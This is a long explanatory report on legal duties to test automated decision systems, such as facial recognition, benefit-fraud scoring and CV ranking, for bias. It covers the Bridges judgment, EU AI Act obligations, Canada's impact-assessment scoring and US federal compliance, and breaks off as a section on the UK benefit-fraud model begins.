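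The force could have made a better case if it had designed the trial to measure error rates for different groups. A police force may well need to test a system on real streets to learn how it performs in poor light or a dense crowd. But after a year of deployments, this force still couldn't say how often the system made mistakes about women or people from ethnic minorities who passed the cameras.

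### What the judgment leaves open

The Court of Appeal concluded that the force had "not done all that they reasonably could". That standard is slightly stricter than taking reasonable steps to find out, because an authority could take several reasonable steps and still leave another undone. The judges didn't need to say how much testing would have been enough, since the force had not commissioned any.

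An independent test comparing error rates between groups would probably satisfy the court, but a supplier's general description of its training data would not. It is less clear whether a supplier's own detailed test results would be enough if the buyer cannot repeat the tests. The buyer should at least ask who ran them, on how many people from each group and at what threshold.

The judgment also does not require an authority to stop using software that it cannot test. Goulding, a lawyer at Liberty, reads it in the presentation *Bridges v South Wales Police* as requiring authorities to investigate bias when manufacturers refuse to help. If an authority tried everything reasonable and still learned nothing, it would presumably have to treat its ignorance as a risk and decide whether the benefits justified taking it. Under the sixth principle, that decision would be the authority's to make,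 provided that it had considered the matter rigorously.

Bridges got a declaration, a formal statement by the court that the force had not complied with the PSED. He had originally asked for damages as well, but both sides eventually agreed that only a declaration was required. They disagreed about its wording, and the court chose the police's version. The court did not order the force to test the software. The judges said only that they "would hope" other forces planning to use the technology would want to satisfy themselves that everything reasonable had been done to prevent bias.

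### Cases and guidance since 2020

Courts have had little opportunity to fill these gaps. According to Panopticon's *AI and Policing*, a legal blog post, more than five years passed before they again discussed AI in public decision-making. They did so in *The King (Shaun Thompson and Silkie Carlo) v The Commissioner of Police* (2026), a High Court case in which the claimants did not raise the PSED.

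In *Artificial Intelligence, equality law and human rights*, Ali-Adib (2025) told a conference of discrimination lawyers that lawsuits about AI are rare in Britain partly because they are so expensive. Claimants may need data scientists as experts, suppliers may be in several countries, and a large company can prolong a case until the other side runs out of money. The Equality and Human Rights Commission (EHRC), Britain's equality regulator, where Ali-Adib is a solicitor, helped to fund a claim by a delivery driver who alleged that Uber Eats' facial recognition had discriminated against him because of his race. The case settled without admission of liability. A court can clarify the PSED only when somebody sues, and Bridges was able to sue with Liberty's support.

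Authorities therefore depend largely on guidance. The EHRC's *Artificial intelligence in public services* (2022) warns that staff who buy an AI system may not understand how it works, which makes it hard to ensure its decisions are fair. In its example, a police force arrests young people and Black people more than others and uses their pictures to train its facial recognition software. The force realises the software is influencing whom it arrests and may be reinforcing existing bias. It suspends the system, considers retraining it on better data and monitors the results.

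The advice on what to do with a bad result is sensible, but the example doesn't explain how the force found the problem. South Wales Police never reached that point, and a force in the same position would need to know which numbers to collect and whom to ask for them. As of February 2026, the page had not changed since September 2022.

The EHRC has been clearer about which systems the duty covers. Its *Meeting your public sector equality duties*, written for health bodies, applies the duty to technology that they already use and to technology that others develop or use on their behalf. The duty therefore covers software that a hospital bought years ago and still uses. Ali-Adib also told the conference that a public body "cannot rely on broad assurances" when a manufacturer refuses to release information. Those words fairly summarise the court's answer to the police, though the court did not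 use them.

### What to ask for in a contract

It is much easier to get information from a supplier before signing a contract than afterwards. The EHRC recommends that authorities contractually require suppliers to comply with the PSED and to provide the information needed for monitoring, according to Whittaker's *Artificial intelligence in public services*, a law firm's article on the guidance. The promise to comply is of little use by itself, because the supplier can make it without disclosing any error rates and the authority remains responsible. The promise of information is more useful if the contract specifies exactly what the supplier must provide.

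The LGA's guide lists dozens of questions for bidders and for the people who draft contracts. Read together with *Bridges*, it suggests that a public buyer should ask for at least the following:

- Error rates for each group, covering both false positives and false negatives, with the number of people tested and the threshold used. An overall figure can hide a problem. In one of the guide's examples, 95% of people are satisfied with a tool, but most of the dissatisfied ones are Asian women over 75 who live in multi-generational households.
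- The right to test the product, or to have an independent expert test it, in conditions like those in which the buyer will use it. If the supplier is worried about its trade secrets, the expert can sign a confidentiality agreement.
- Notice of every new version, with new test results. Roberts said that NEC typically released a new version of its algorithm once a year, so a test can be out of date within months although the duty continues.
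- Monitoring data that include the denominators, such as the number of claimants in each group whom a fraud-detection tool scored. For live facial recognition, where keeping such data would weaken a privacy safeguard, the buyer will have to rely more on separate tests.
- Permission to publish the results. Goulding's presentation treats publication of testing as an open question after *Bridges*. A confidentiality agreement cannot remove a council's obligations under freedom of information law, the LGA warns, though exemptions for commercial interests or confidential information may apply.
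- The right to suspend the system or end the contract if tests reveal a disparity that the authority cannot justify, or if the supplier stops providing information.

The buyer should also decide in advance what result would be unacceptable. The ICO's *Contracts and third parties*, part of an audit toolkit from the UK's data protection regulator, advises organisations to decide what level of accuracy is acceptable before procurement and to put accuracy targets in the contract. An authority could do the same for differences between groups. Otherwise, once it has paid for the software and trained its staff, it may be tempted to accept whatever gap appears.

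The LGA's guide includes an example in which a council interviews four companies that want to supply a chatbot. Two can't answer questions about the PSED or the diversity of their training data, and another can't guarantee that residents' data will stay in the UK. The council rejects all three and hires the fourth, which agrees to report satisfaction rates by language every month. A real council might find that no supplier gives satisfactory answers, and the guide says that deciding not to buy is then a legitimate outcome. That decision is harder for a council that has already cut the staff the software was going to replace.

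The Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), a report by MPs and peers, says that large developers have far too much freedom to pass liability on to deployers, who are often less powerful and not in the best position to identify risks. This is a reasonable criticism of the law that the court had to apply in *Bridges*. The PSED put the whole burden on a regional police force, although NEC knew far more about the software. But deployers should keep the duty, because it gives them a strong argument in negotiations. A police force can tell every bidder that it cannot lawfully rely on unverified assurances, and a supplier will find that harder to dismiss if other forces say the same.

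The government plans to supplement the PSED with more specific rules on facial recognition. The Home Office's *New legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics, facial recognition* (2026), published on 4 November, announced plans to legislate for the police and other public bodies that use the technology. The government also plans an independent oversight body with powers to monitor compliance and enforce standards. Depending on the powers Parliament gives it, the body might be able to demand evidence of testing without waiting for someone like Bridges to sue.

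## What European Union law asks of providers and of deployers

The EU AI Act requires the provider of an AI system to examine it before selling it, and the deployer to monitor it in use. These duties apply only to *high-risk* systems, the category with the strictest requirements short of a ban. Annex III of the Act lists the main high-risk uses, which include hiring, credit scoring, public benefits, policing and biometrics such as facial recognition. Some AI systems in regulated products, such as lifts and medical devices, are also high-risk.

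Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 amended the AI Act and entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). It postponed the duties for high-risk systems but left most of their content unchanged. A law firm's consolidated text, Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), marks each change.

### What the provider must do

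Article 9 requires the provider to run a risk management process for as long as the system exists. The provider must identify known and reasonably foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, estimate them for normal use and foreseeable misuse, and take steps to reduce them. Any remaining risk must be acceptable, and in practice the provider decides whether it is.

Article 10 requires the provider to examine the system's training and test data for biases likely to lead to unlawful discrimination, and to take measures to detect, prevent and reduce them. The data must also suit the setting where deployers will use the system. A CV-ranking tool trained on applications to software firms in Dublin might fail this requirement if the provider sold it for hiring warehouse staff in Naples.

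The provider must test the system before sale, against metrics and "probabilistic thresholds" set in advance, so that it can't choose a more lenient threshold after seeing a bad result. Article 9 doesn't name the metrics, and a provider might prefer to measure only overall accuracy. Annex IV makes that harder by requiring the technical documentation to cover the system's accuracy for specific groups and the metrics for "potentially discriminatory impacts", where these apply, along with dated and signed test reports. Unlike New York City's bias audit law, the Act prescribes no formula. It also sets no maximum gap between groups.

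Article 17 also requires the provider to have a quality management system, with written policies and procedures on thirteen subjects, including how often the provider tests, how it handles data and which managers are accountable for what. Small firms can do this on a smaller scale.

Article 13 should help deployers that face the kind of secrecy South Wales Police met. The provider has to supply instructions that state how accurate the system is, what could make it less accurate and which foreseeable circumstances could put fundamental rights at risk. But it must report performance for specific groups only "when appropriate", and a reluctant provider will probably argue that reporting it isn't appropriate. Deployers have no general right to the technical documentation, which the provider keeps for the authorities for ten years.

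After the sale, Article 72 requires the provider to collect and analyse data on how the system performs, some of which may come from deployers. If the provider has reason to think the system breaks the rules, it must correct, disable, withdraw or recall the system and inform deployers where applicable. The provider must also report serious incidents to the authorities, usually within 15 days. Serious incidents include breaches of EU law that protects fundamental rights, so unlawful discrimination probably counts.

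The original Act required the European Commission to impose a standard template for monitoring plans. Legislators have replaced that requirement with guidance and a voluntary template, due by 2 September 2027. *The 47 recitals of the Digital Omnibus on AI*, an online copy of the reasons that legislators attached to the amendments, presents the change as giving providers flexibility. The change will also make it harder for inspectors to compare providers' monitoring.

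### Who checks the provider's work

Before selling a high-risk system, the provider must complete a *conformity assessment*, the procedure for showing that the system meets the Act's requirements. For some systems this involves a *notified body*, an independent organisation designated by a national authority to do such assessments.

| System | Who assesses it |
|---|---|
| Annex III systems other than biometrics, for example for hiring, credit scoring or public benefits | The provider |
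| Biometric systems, such as facial recognition and emotion recognition | The provider or a notified body, at the provider's choice, if the provider has fully applied official standards; otherwise a notified body |
| AI in regulated products, such as medical devices | Whoever the rules for that product require |

The official standards are *harmonised standards*, which European standards organisations write at the Commission's request. Once they exist, providers of facial recognition that follow them in full will be able to assess themselves too. When police or immigration authorities will use a biometric system that needs outside assessment, a public regulator assesses it instead of the notified body.

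To self-assess under Annex VI, a provider checks its quality management system against Article 17, its technical documentation against the Act's requirements, and its development process and monitoring against that documentation. It then signs a declaration of conformity and attaches the CE marking. When a notified body does the assessment, it also examines the training and testing data where relevant, can demand further tests, and must run its own if the provider's tests do not satisfy it.

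Self-assessment has practical advantages. The provider has the data, knows how it built the system and can fix a fault as soon as it finds one. An outside body would have to repeat its work after every substantial modification, which might discourage providers from improving their products. There may also be too few such bodies. Article 43 allows the Commission to extend outside assessment to the rest of Annex III, but requires it to consider whether notified bodies have the capacity and how well self-assessment is working. Providers that assess themselves badly risk fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, and must open their documentation and data to the authorities where necessary.

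The objection to self-assessment is that the provider chooses the test, judges the result and loses sales if the system fails. Nobody outside the company has to read the file before a council or an employer gets the product. Later inspection is a safeguard only if an authority has the staff and a reason to look, and the legislators cited delays in setting up national authorities as a reason for postponing the duties.

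Notified bodies would not fully solve this. The provider normally chooses which one to use, and even a rigorous body cannot know how the system will treat a particular council's claimants. Self-assessment is probably tolerable where the deployer does its own testing, but much riskier where it takes the CE marking as proof that the system is fair. The EU could reduce that risk without involving more outside bodies by requiring providers to give every deployer their test results for each group.

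### What remains for the deployer

Article 26 contains the deployer's main duties. For a high-risk system it must:

- use the system according to the provider's instructions;
- assign people to oversee it who have the necessary competence, training, authority and support;
- ensure that any input data it controls are relevant and sufficiently representative for the system's purpose;
- monitor the system on the basis of the instructions and, where relevant, inform the provider;
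- suspend the system, and tell the provider or distributor and the regulator, if it has reason to think that following the instructions may endanger health, safety or fundamental rights;
- report serious incidents immediately, to the provider first;
- keep the logs under its control for at least six months;
- tell people that it is using an Annex III system to make, or help make, decisions about them.

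A deployer that breaches Article 26 faces the same maximum fines as a provider.

The deployer's duties include no express duty to compare results for different groups. The closest is the duty to monitor the system, but the provider's instructions largely determine what the deployer has to look for. An employer must compare shortlisting rates for men and women every quarter if the instructions require it, but if they cover only software faults and missing data, the employer can follow them carefully for years without noticing that the tool is biased toward men. Banks have even more latitude, because they satisfy the monitoring duty by following the financial rules on internal governance.

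The duty to suspend a system applies only to a deployer that already has some reason for concern, and the AI Act requires no yearly review like the one in Colorado's 2024 Act.

The logs may not help much. They record what the system did, but they cannot show a disparity between groups unless someone links them to data on sex, age or ethnicity. The six-month minimum for keeping them is also short for an employer that recruits graduates once a year, since it could delete one year's logs before the next year's applications arrive. The Act requires a period "appropriate to the intended purpose", so such an employer should keep them for longer.

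### The fundamental rights impact assessment

Some deployers must also write a fundamental rights impact assessment before they first use a system. Article 27 applies to public bodies, and to private organisations that provide public services, for every use in Annex III except critical infrastructure. It also applies to any deployer that uses AI for credit scoring or for pricing life and health insurance. A bank that uses AI to score borrowers must therefore write an assessment, but a supermarket that uses it to score job applicants does not have to.

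The assessment has six parts:

1. the process in which the deployer will use the system;
2. how long and how often it will use it;
3. the groups of people likely to be affected;
4. the specific risks of harm to those groups, taking into account the provider's information;
5. how people will oversee the system;
6. what the deployer will do if the harm occurs, including its arrangements for complaints.

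Only the fourth part calls for anything like an investigation, and how much it requires is unclear. A council could write that the software might flag some groups more often than others, without finding out whether it does. On a stricter reading, a risk is hardly "specific" until the council has some evidence about its size. That reading suits the purpose better, but the Act lets deployers in similar cases rely on their own earlier assessments or on one from the provider, so many will probably start by copying one of these. *The Fundamental Rights Impact Assessment (FRIA) in the AI Act* (Mantelero, 2024) proposes key elements of a model template for anyone who wants more than six headings to work from.

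The deployer then sends the results to the *market surveillance authority*, the national regulator for the system, on a form that the Commission's AI Office has to develop. The deployer doesn't have to wait for approval, but it must update the information if any of the six parts goes out of date.

Sanctions for skipping the fundamental rights impact assessment are weaker than those for breaching the deployer's other duties. The article that sets the €15 million maximum fine covers breaches of Article 26 but not of Article 27, which requires the assessment, so any fine for skipping it will depend on national law. Police forces that want to use live facial recognition have a stronger reason to comply, because Article 5 lets a court or independent authority permit its use only after the force has completed the assessment.

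The 2026 amendments changed how this assessment relates to the *data protection impact assessment*, a similar exercise under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). Previously, it had to "complement" the data protection assessment. Now a deployer can refer to the relevant parts of the data protection assessment or paste them in, and the AI Office's form must allow for this where relevant. The change is modest, since the law firm Freshfields already envisaged an assessment covering both laws under the old wording. It saves duplicated work, but a council whose data protection assessment dealt mainly with hacking and leaks could fill the form with references to pages that barely mention discrimination.

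### Permission to test, but no duty

A deployer cannot check how its software treats disabled people or ethnic minorities without knowing who belongs to those groups. The GDPR generally forbids organisations to process data about disability or ethnicity, which are *special categories* of data, as are religion and sexual orientation. The original AI Act made an exception only for providers of high-risk systems, to let them look for bias.

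The new Article 4a extends the exception to deployers and to systems that are not high-risk. The *Digital Omnibus on AI* (European Parliament and Council of the European Union, 2026) explains that deployers' own actions can also cause bias, and gives the example of risk scores for people applying for permits or licences. Article 4a already applies, so deployers can use it long before their other duties begin.

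Deployers may process this data only where strictly necessary to detect and correct bias that is likely to harm people's health, safety or fundamental rights or lead to unlawful discrimination. They may do so only if other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would be inadequate for the task. They must limit reuse of the data, control who sees it, record why they needed it, and delete it once they have corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever comes first.

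The deployer must also keep the data from "other parties", which could make it difficult to use an outside tester. In *Bridges*, the Court of Appeal accepted independent verification as a way to investigate, and a deployer without statisticians would probably hire someone to do it. It is unclear whether a contractor working under the deployer's instructions counts as another party. The safest course is for the tester to supply the method and for the deployer's own staff to run it and give the tester only the totals.

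Sex and age are not special categories of personal data. A deployer can therefore compare results for men and women, or for older and younger people, without relying on Article 4a, if it has an ordinary legal basis for using the data. This makes the need for sensitive data a weak reason for doing no testing.

Article 4a's provision on deployers "does not create any obligation" to look for bias. Deployers are permitted to look, whereas Article 10 requires providers of high-risk systems to do so. The provision doesn't cancel duties under other laws, but neither Article 26 nor Article 27 expressly requires deployers to look for bias. The AI Act therefore probably doesn't require deployers to test their systems, unless the provider's instructions require it or a court reads the Article 27 rights assessment strictly.

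There are reasons to leave the choice to deployers. An employer that hires eight people a year would learn almost nothing from comparing them by ethnicity, and would have to ask every applicant for this sensitive information to do it. That justifies exempting small deployers, as Colorado does, but not an organisation that scores 20,000 people a year. Leaving the choice to deployers also means that those with the most to fear from the result are the least likely to make the comparison.

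The data protection impact assessment fills part of this gap. Article 35 of the GDPR requires one when an organisation plans to process personal data in a way likely to create a high risk for people. This specifically includes systematic and extensive profiling that leads to decisions with legal or similarly significant effects. The organisation must describe the processing, judge whether it is necessary and proportionate, assess the risks to people's rights and freedoms, and explain how it will reduce them. If a high risk would remain, the organisation must consult the data protection regulator before starting.

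The GDPR duty to carry out a data protection impact assessment has applied since 2018 and binds private employers as well as public bodies. Discrimination is one of the risks the GDPR is meant to address. Article 26 of the AI Act will require deployers to use the provider's instructions when they write the assessment, which should give them better figures to start from. But the GDPR does not require them to calculate anything for each group. An assessment that claims a low risk of discrimination without giving figures is weak, but the deployer will find this out only if a regulator reads it.

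### Why the duties start later

The high-risk duties were due to start on 2 August 2026 for the uses in Annex III and on 2 August 2027 for AI in regulated products. An amendment moved these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, respectively. The Commission had proposed linking the delay to the readiness of supporting measures, but legislators chose fixed dates, according to A&O Shearman's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). Fixed dates at least prevent slow work on standards from postponing the duties indefinitely.

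Legislators gave two main reasons for not keeping the original date. The harmonised standards were late, so providers did not know exactly how to comply, and member states had been slow to set up the authorities that would supervise providers. They argued that keeping the date would have raised costs too much.

These are fair reasons to give providers more time, but they are less persuasive for deployers. A council can list the groups its software affects, or count how often the software flags each of them, without a European technical standard. Deployers do depend on the provider's instructions for some of their work, which is an argument for starting both sets of duties together. But the rights assessment could still have started on time, with deployers adding the provider's figures later.

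The treatment of older systems may matter more than the delay. Under Article 111, the high-risk rules will apply to an Annex III system that was on the market before 2 December 2027 only if its design changes significantly after that date. *The 47 recitals of the Digital Omnibus on AI* adds that a provider which has lawfully sold one unit by then can keep selling others of the same type and model. Systems intended for public authorities lose this exemption on 2 August 2030, but there is no end date for systems intended for private firms. Many products will lose the exemption because their makers redesign them, but a provider now has a reason to avoid calling a change significant.

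### A council with a benefit-fraud score

If the council in the earlier example were in an EU country, its software for flagging suspicious housing benefit claims would probably be high-risk. Annex III covers systems that public authorities use to evaluate eligibility for essential benefits, or to reduce, revoke or reclaim them. The software's purpose is to find payments to stop, even if it only chooses which claims to investigate. The Act exempts some systems that only do preparatory work, but never those that profile individuals, as a personal fraud score does.

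If the council bought the software, the supplier is the provider and assesses its own product. If the council had the software made for it and uses it under its own name, the council is the provider as well as the deployer, and must do the risk management, testing and documentation itself. Either way, the council must register its use in an EU database and may not use a system that the provider has failed to register.

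The council also needs both impact assessments. Suppose that in a year it scores 20,000 claimants, investigates everyone the software flags, and finds these results:

| | Claimants scored | Flagged | Flagged but claiming correctly | Wrongly flagged, as a share of all scored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disabled | 4,000 | 400 | 320 | 8% |
| Not disabled | 16,000 | 600 | 360 | 2.25% |

Disabled claimants are more than three times as likely to face a needless investigation. These percentages are not quite false positive rates, because nobody has checked the claims that the software did not flag. The council may already know from the benefit claims which claimants are disabled. It could use that information for this comparison under Article 4a if it met the conditions.

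After seeing the table, the council arguably has reason to think that the software endangers fundamental rights. It would then have to suspend the software and tell the supplier and the regulator. A council that never made the table would have no such reason and could keep using the software, at least until a claimant sued. The Act therefore gives a council that is worried about what it might find some incentive not to investigate. A strict reading of the rights assessment requirement would remove most of that incentive, because failing to investigate would itself be a breach.

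### An employer with a CV-ranking tool

The Act also covers the London retailer from the earlier example when it hires in Paris. Annex III lists systems that filter job applications or evaluate candidates. The Commission's draft guidelines on classification treat tools that score, rank or shortlist candidates as high-risk, according to *Employment Spotlight*, a summary by the law firm McCann FitzGerald. The guidelines will not be binding. The Commission intends to adopt a final version by the end of 2026, according to Secure Privacy's *EU AI Act High-Risk Classification 2026*. It has also promised separate guidance on what deployers must do, in its *Draft Guidelines on the classification on high-risk AI general principles* (2026).

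The supplier assesses the tool itself. The retailer has to follow the instructions, put trained staff in charge, monitor the tool, keep the logs and tell applicants about it. If it uses the tool on existing staff, for example to choose whom to promote, it must first inform them and their representatives. The duty on input data could matter if the supplier designed the tool for complete, typed CVs and the Paris shops feed it scanned application forms, because this may make the tool less accurate for people who apply on paper.

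The retailer does not have to write a fundamental rights impact assessment, because it is a private company that provides no public service. It will almost certainly need a data protection impact assessment, since it is profiling applicants on a large scale for decisions that matter to them. That requirement is its strongest legal reason to compare shortlisting rates. The retailer could compare the rates for men and women first, then decide whether ethnicity justifies the extra safeguards of Article 4a. If it buys the tool before December 2027 and the supplier never changes the design significantly, the data protection assessment may be the only one of these documents it ever has to produce.

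The retailer could also become a provider, with far more duties than it expects. Under Article 25, this happens if a deployer substantially modifies a high-risk system, which might include retraining the tool on its own past hires, or changes the purpose of another system in a way that makes it high-risk. A manager who routinely has a general-purpose chatbot rank CVs may therefore make the retailer legally responsible for the resulting system's risk management, bias examination and conformity assessment. The chatbot's maker would normally have to provide information and technical access, but not if it had clearly specified that customers must not turn its product into a high-risk system.

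## Assessing government systems before and during use

A government body that wants to use software to make decisions about people usually does its own assessment of the software. In the EU, it will complete a fundamental rights impact assessment with six headings. Canadian federal departments fill in a scored questionnaire, and the score determines which other safeguards they need. US federal agencies decide whether a system is *high-impact* and, if it is, must follow a fixed list of practices or stop using it.

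### Canada's scored questionnaire

The Directive on Automated Decision-Making covers software that makes or supports an administrative decision about a client, even if a human makes the final decision. Before launching such a system, the department must complete an Algorithmic Impact Assessment. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*, last updated in May 2026, describes the assessment's questionnaire and scoring.

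The 65 questions about risk are worth up to 169 points: 55 for the data the system uses, 52 for its likely impact on people, and 62 for the project, the system, the algorithm and the type of decision. Another 41 questions, worth up to 77 points, cover mitigation measures such as consultation, audit trails and processes for checking data for bias.

The department fills in the questionnaire at the start of the design phase, so it knows which safeguards to plan for, and again before launch, to check that the answers match what it built. It publishes the second version. After that, it must review the assessment on a schedule and whenever the system's functions or scope change.

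The score works as follows:

1. Add up the risk points.
2. If the mitigation score is at least 80% of the maximum, which means 62 points or more, deduct 15% from the risk points.
3. Express the result as a percentage of 169. Up to 25% is Level I (little or no impact), 26% to 50% is Level II (moderate), 51% to 75% is Level III (high), and anything above that is Level IV (very high).

Suppose a department wants to use software to flag suspicious benefit claims. Its first answers give 90 risk points and 61 mitigation points. The table shows what happens if the department changes a few of its answers.

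| | Risk points | Mitigation points | Final score | Level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First answers | 90 | 61 (79.2%) | 90 (53.3%) | III |
| One more mitigation point | 90 | 62 (80.5%) | 76.5 (45.3%) | II |
| Six fewer risk points | 84 | 61 (79.2%) | 84 (49.7%) | II |

One mitigation point moves the system from high to moderate impact. Any scoring system with cut-offs has cases like this, but the deduction here is large enough that a department with good mitigation would need about 150 of the 169 risk points to reach Level IV.

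The last row could describe a team that didn't know some of the answers, because the instructions tell departments to choose the lowest-scoring option when an answer is unknown. This is sensible for mitigation questions, since a department gets no credit for a safeguard it can't confirm. But on risk questions, a team that has not found out how its software affects disabled claimants may get a lower score than one that has looked and found a problem. The Court of Appeal refused to let South Wales Police benefit from this kind of ignorance.

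### What each level adds

The 2023 version of the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* set these requirements. The Treasury Board has since amended the directive, so some details may have changed.

| | Level I | Level II | Level III | Level IV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bias testing before launch | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Published impact assessment | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
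| Published peer review | No | At least one expert | At least one expert | At least two experts |
| Notice to the people affected | No | Yes | Yes, with a description of the system | Yes, with a description of the system |
| Human makes the final decision | Not required | Not required | Required | Required |
| Special approval | None | None | The department's most senior official | The Treasury Board |

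If the benefits department in the example dropped from Level III to Level II, it would no longer have to publish a description of the system, obtain a senior signature or have a human make each final decision. It would still have to test for bias whatever answers it gave, which is the best feature of the design. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) confirms that bias testing still applies at every level and peer review from Level II.

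The duty to test is loosely worded, however. A department must develop "processes" to test the data and the underlying model for unintended bias. The 2023 text does not specify a metric or a maximum gap between groups, and it does not expressly require the department to publish the results. A peer reviewer may ask to see them at Level II and above, but at Level I a department can run a weak test without any outsider noticing.

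Peer reviewers can come from universities, campaign groups, other public bodies or private contractors. The department chooses and consults the reviewers, which is a weakness, but it must publish the full review or a plain-language summary of the findings. It can instead publish the system's specifications in a peer-reviewed journal.

When a department buys proprietary software, the directive also requires the government to keep the right to access and test it where an audit, investigation or court case makes this necessary, and to authorise outsiders to do so. Such a right would have helped South Wales Police when NEC would not disclose the make-up of its training data.

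### What Canadian departments have published

Canadian agencies had published 22 assessments by 2024, according to the World Privacy Forum's *AI Governance on the Ground*. One was for a Transport Canada programme that targets air cargo before loading. The Open Government Portal also has an assessment of a border agency smartphone app that uses facial recognition, which the agency updated in February 2026. The Treasury Board Secretariat, which maintains the assessment questionnaire, has completed it for its own staffing pilot.

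Twenty-two is a small number for a national government five years after the directive took effect, but it is not a compliance rate, because the directive excludes systems still in testing and those not used in decisions about clients. Departments also had until 24 June 2026 to make existing systems comply (*SCITUS*, 2026).

After its third periodic review of the directive, in 2023, the Treasury Board extended it to internal services and required departments to publish the assessment and the peer review findings before launch, when a critical review can still affect the decision to launch. The Secretariat has also written a guide to "improve the consistency and quality of questionnaire responses", according to GCWiki's *Treasury Board Directive on Automated Decision Making*, which suggests that departments had been answering inconsistently.

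Neither change shows whether completing the questionnaire ever led a department to alter or abandon a system. *Bureaucratic Silences* (2026), a study of Canada's public register of AI systems, notes that how well impact assessments work depends on institutional incentives and on how organisations carry them out.

### The US minimum practices

Memorandum M-25-21 uses a definition rather than a score to identify high-impact AI systems. A system is high-impact if its output is "a principal basis" for a decision or action with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on rights or safety. The memorandum lists uses that agencies must presume to be high-impact, including fraud detection in government services, hiring for federal jobs and identifying criminal suspects. An official can rebut the presumption in writing.

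For a high-impact system, the agency must:

- test it before use in a way that reflects expected real-world outcomes;
- write an impact assessment covering the system's purpose and expected benefit, the quality of its data, its potential effects on privacy and civil rights, its costs and a timetable for reassessment;
- monitor it for adverse effects, including possible breaches of civil rights law;
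- train its operators and provide human oversight;
- offer human review and appeals where appropriate, and a way for the public to give feedback.

Someone in the agency who did not help develop the system must review the assessment, and a named official must sign to accept the risk. An agency that can't see the supplier's code or data must still test the system. It can query the system and observe the outputs, or give the supplier test data and obtain the results. These instructions are much clearer than anything the Court of Appeal said in *Bridges* about how to test a secret product.

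The memorandum is less clear about what agencies should test for. Langevin (2026) explains in *Who Governs Government AI?* that the 2024 version directed agencies to identify and mitigate effects on equity and to monitor for discrimination by AI. The current version requires agencies to document potential effects on civil rights, but does not direct them to compare error rates or outcomes between groups.

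Agencies can skip some or all of these practices and still use a system if they have a waiver or are running a qualifying pilot. The agency's chief AI officer can waive a practice if following it would increase risk overall or create "an unacceptable impediment to critical agency operations". The officer must recertify the waiver every year, report it to the Office of Management and Budget (OMB) and publish a summary. Pilots are exempt if they are limited in scale and duration and the chief AI officer has certified them, but the agency must still apply the practices where practicable.

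Agencies had until 3 April 2026 to document compliance. If a high-impact system did not comply by then, the agency had to "safely discontinue" it. None of the other regimes compared earlier has such a direct sanction for failing to investigate.

### What agencies did by the deadline

Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) counted 445 high-impact uses among the more than 3,600 AI uses that agencies reported for 2025. More than 85% of the high-impact uses already in operation lacked some of the required information about safeguards. Agencies compiled most of their lists of uses before the deadline, and a blank field may mean that an agency ran a test but didn't record it. But agencies had been working on similar practices since the 2024 memorandum.

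The news site FedScoop then asked 28 agencies what they had done. Its report, FedScoop's *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready*, describes very uneven results:

- Veterans Affairs filled in all nine compliance fields for its 90 high-impact systems in operation. It retired another four or moved them back to an earlier stage.
- The Department of Labor said it had paused or discontinued any system that fell short.
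- NASA said its only high-impact system had proper guardrails, but its own inventory showed that monitoring was unfinished and that nobody had completed the independent review.
- The Department of Energy relabelled two Microsoft Copilot tools as not high-impact.
- Homeland Security, Justice, Transportation, Commerce, and Health and Human Services had not posted updates.

Veterans Affairs provides the best evidence that a deadline can produce large-scale compliance, though outsiders cannot judge the quality of its tests from completed fields. The Department of Energy's change may have been reasonable, since a general office assistant is rarely a principal basis for decisions about people.

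Homeland Security posted its update in July, more than three months late. The update filled in most of the missing information, according to FedScoop's *Homeland Security’s updated AI inventory raises more questions than it answers* (2026). But Customs and Border Protection downgraded an identity tool for travellers without giving a reason and deleted its earlier description of safeguards. Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) moved a licence plate reader back to "pilot", which can exempt it from the practices, although the tool had been operational since September 2025. ICE also retired a CV-screening tool and a score it had used since 2019 to predict which noncitizens might abscond. The inventory does not show that the memorandum caused either retirement.

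### Deciding that a system is not high-impact

An agency that decides a system is not high-impact does not have to follow any of the listed practices. Agencies decided this for 110 uses that they had to presume were high-impact, according to FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB*. Many argued that the output was not a "principal basis" for any decision.

In August 2026 the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), which oversees federal hiring, encouraged agencies to use this argument. OPM wrote in a memo that AI that helps evaluate job applicants is generally not high-impact if an official independently reviews the data and reasoning before adopting the result. FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use* (2026) quotes OPM's view that the official's review then supplies "the decision's own justification".

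That is true of an official who studies every application. But suppose software ranks 800 applicants and the official reads the top 50. The official can justify the choice among those 50, but only the software has assessed the other 750. Its ranking is plainly a principal basis for the decision about them, and a test for bias would need to include them. Staff shortages also make careful review less likely. Will (2026) reports in *Keeping a human in the AI loop is ‘untenable’ due to cuts* that an Agriculture Department official said cuts had made keeping a human in the loop "untenable".

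Sorelle Friedler, a computer scientist who worked on the earlier policy, told FedScoop that it would be much easier to determine whether AI plays any part in a decision. Her test would cover more trivial uses, but agencies would find it harder to argue that it doesn't apply to them.

The Small Business Administration shows what can happen when nobody outside an agency checks how it classifies its AI uses. In April it was among the agencies that had identified no high-impact uses. Its inspector general later found that its inventory omitted a pilot for detecting fraud in pandemic loans. Managers said the pilot was not high-impact, "even though the model would be potentially flagging loans as fraudulent", according to FedScoop's *SBA gets another push to step up its AI game* (2026). The inspector general disagreed, and was probably right, since fraud detection is on the memorandum's list. The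 agency has accepted all six of the inspector general's recommendations, including one to identify high-impact uses better.

### The benefit-fraud model in Britain

The UK Department for Work and Pensions uses a machine-learning model to help decide which benefit claims staff should check for fraud. The model covers claims for advances of Universal Credit, the main working-age benefit. In February 2024 the department carried out a fairness analysis to test whether the model wrongly flagged people from some groups more often than others.

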